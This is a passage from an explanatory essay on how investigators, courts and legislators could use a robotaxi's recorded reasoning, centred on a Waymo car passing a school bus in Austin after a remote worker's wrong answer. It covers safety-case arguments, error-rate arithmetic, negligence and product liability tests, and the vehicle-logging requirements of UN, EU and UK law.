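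A why-because graph shows the causes that investigators accepted. An argument graph also keeps the explanations they rejected and the evidence against each, which helps a reader who still believes one of them. The two therefore work well together, with an argument supporting each arrow in the why-because graph. Argument graphs can't replace the tests, though, because a set of arguments can be consistent and still leave out a cause that nobody thought of, such as a remote operator who had too many cars to supervise.

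### Checking the manufacturer's safety argument

Investigators can also use an accident to check the argument that a product was safe enough to release. Many manufacturers of safety-critical systems draw that argument in goal structuring notation, developed at the University of York. Its diagrams divide a main claim, or goal, into smaller goals until each rests on evidence, and show the strategy and assumptions behind each division. The current version of the notation's standard lets critics add challenges to a claim or to the link between claims, much like rebutting and undercutting defeaters.

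A company that runs robotaxis might use the following argument, which is invented and is not Waymo's.

| Part of the argument | Content | Comparison with the Austin incident |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | The car stays stopped while a school bus has active signals | Violated |
| Goal 1 | The software recognises active signals or asks for help | Consistent with the record, because it asked |
| Goal 2 | Remote workers answer correctly | False in this case |
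| Assumption | The answer is still true when the car receives it | Not the problem, because the signals stayed active |
| Evidence for goal 2 | Results from testing the workers | Did the tests include a bus seen from across several lanes? |

The comparison shows which part of the argument needs attention. How much damage the incident does depends on the wording of goal 2. If the company claimed that workers always answer correctly, one wrong answer refutes it. Most companies would claim a rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of at least one error in *n* independent answers is

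1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error is about 5% after 500 answers, so an error would be surprising, but about 86% after 20,000, so one would be expected. The company therefore has to keep every question and answer, including those that led to no incident, so that others can check the claim.

A machine's argument record would make this comparison easier if the engineers used the same premises in the safety argument and the machine's argument. The safety argument includes the general claim that remote workers answer correctly, and the machine's argument has the corresponding premise that the worker's answer is reliable. An investigator who found that premise false would know to re-examine the general claim.

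### What a court has to decide

A court must decide whether someone is liable for an accident. Safety investigators avoid that question, partly so that people will speak openly to them, as Winfield and colleagues explain. US law even bars NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages, so the lawyers in such a case would want the machine's record itself.

In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In a product liability case, the main questions are whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. A machine's argument helps answer some of these questions more than others.

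| Legal question | What the argument record could contribute | What else the court needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The premises and priorities behind the action, and what would have changed it | Evidence that the arguments controlled the action, and that another action would have avoided the harm |
| Breach of duty | Which risks and options the software took into account | What the company knew, and what a reasonable company would have done |
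| Defect | A false premise, a missing rule or a bad ranking | The level of safety that the law or the public expects |
| Foreseeability | The same failure in earlier records from the fleet | Whether the company saw those records or should have looked |

The record would help most in establishing causation. If the Austin robotaxi had injured a child, the company might say that the worker's answer caused the collision, and the worker might blame the software for asking a confusing question. Both could be right, because an event can have more than one cause. The record would help show what the car would have done with a different answer, and for a small program, a tool such as soid could prove it. The court would still need a reconstruction of the road to determine whether the child would have escaped injury.

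Breach concerns the conduct of people and companies, so good reasoning by the software is not a defence in itself. One well-known American formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. When a car is unsure about a school bus, staying put for another minute costs very little and the possible loss is a child's life, so even a small probability would justify waiting. The robotaxi's record could show whether waiting was among the options. The decision that matters in law, however, is the one by which engineers allowed a single remote answer to release the car.

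A company can't show that it took reasonable care merely by pointing to human drivers who broke the same law, but their behavior is relevant to how much risk the software adds. At least five other vehicles passed the Austin bus, and before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

A single record is nearly useless for showing foreseeability, because it concerns one moment and the question is what the company could have anticipated. Dates showing when the company learned of a problem are more helpful. Waymo's engineers had found the cause by October 2025, and the recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. A lawyer for someone injured in early November could argue that the company knew about the danger by then. If the same bad premise had appeared for weeks in argument records from the whole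 fleet, the lawyer could argue for an earlier and more exact date.

Courts will also have to decide how far to trust the record. In England and Wales, they have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting software. Courts should not extend this presumption to argument records. The party relying on a record should have to show that nobody altered it, and that blocking a recorded argument in a replay changes the system's action as predicted.

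### What the law requires machines to record

Legislators have mostly required companies to record events. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's supervision. It requires a data storage system that records, among other things, when the automation starts, stops, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second.

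The regulation also requires some of these entries to include a reason, chosen from a list of categories. The categories for a request that the driver take over include a planned event, a system failure and an unavailable driver. An entry might therefore show that the car asked the driver to take over because of an unplanned event, without identifying the event or the alternatives. A separate rule, UN Regulation 160, requires an event data recorder that stores values such as speed and braking for the last few seconds before a crash.

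Neither recorder was designed for an incident like the one in Austin, where there was no crash, no driver to take over and no emergency manoeuvre. A system that met only these minimum requirements might not have recorded the moment when the robotaxi set off past the bus. The United States also does not apply these UN regulations, which makes NHTSA's power to demand information more important.

Article 12 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor the system after its sale. It does not require the logs to include reasons for the system's decisions. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it covers fields such as employment and credit, not a vehicle's choice of manoeuvre. Most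 of the Act does not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, though the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require companies to collect and share information as a condition of authorising their vehicles. It also provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame or liability, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The Act does not require a record of reasons, but the regulations that will set out the details could. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

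The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

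| Law | What it requires | Does it require reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A dated entry for listed events | Only a category, for some events |
| UN Regulation 160 | Vehicle data from just before a crash | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Information that regulations may specify | Not in the Act itself |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of relevant evidence when a court orders it | Only if the manufacturer has evidence of them |

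The last row leaves a gap, because a court can order a manufacturer to hand over its records, and even to compile new documents from them, but it can't recover reasons that the software never stored. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer a sparse log. The directive's presumptions create an incentive to record more, because a manufacturer with no readable account of its product's decision will find it harder to rebut a claim that the product was defective. Which effect is stronger will depend on how readily courts use the presumptions.

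Legislators could close the gap with a modest requirement that vehicles store, for each change of manoeuvre, the premises the software used, the source of each premise, the options it rejected and the rule or ranking it used to choose. Recording the source of each premise would have been enough to lead an investigator from the bus in Austin to the worker in Novi. A learned controller that chooses manoeuvres directly could not fully comply, because it has no such premises to store. Regulators would have to either accept a record of its inputs and a working copy of the software, or require a different design for that part of the vehicle.
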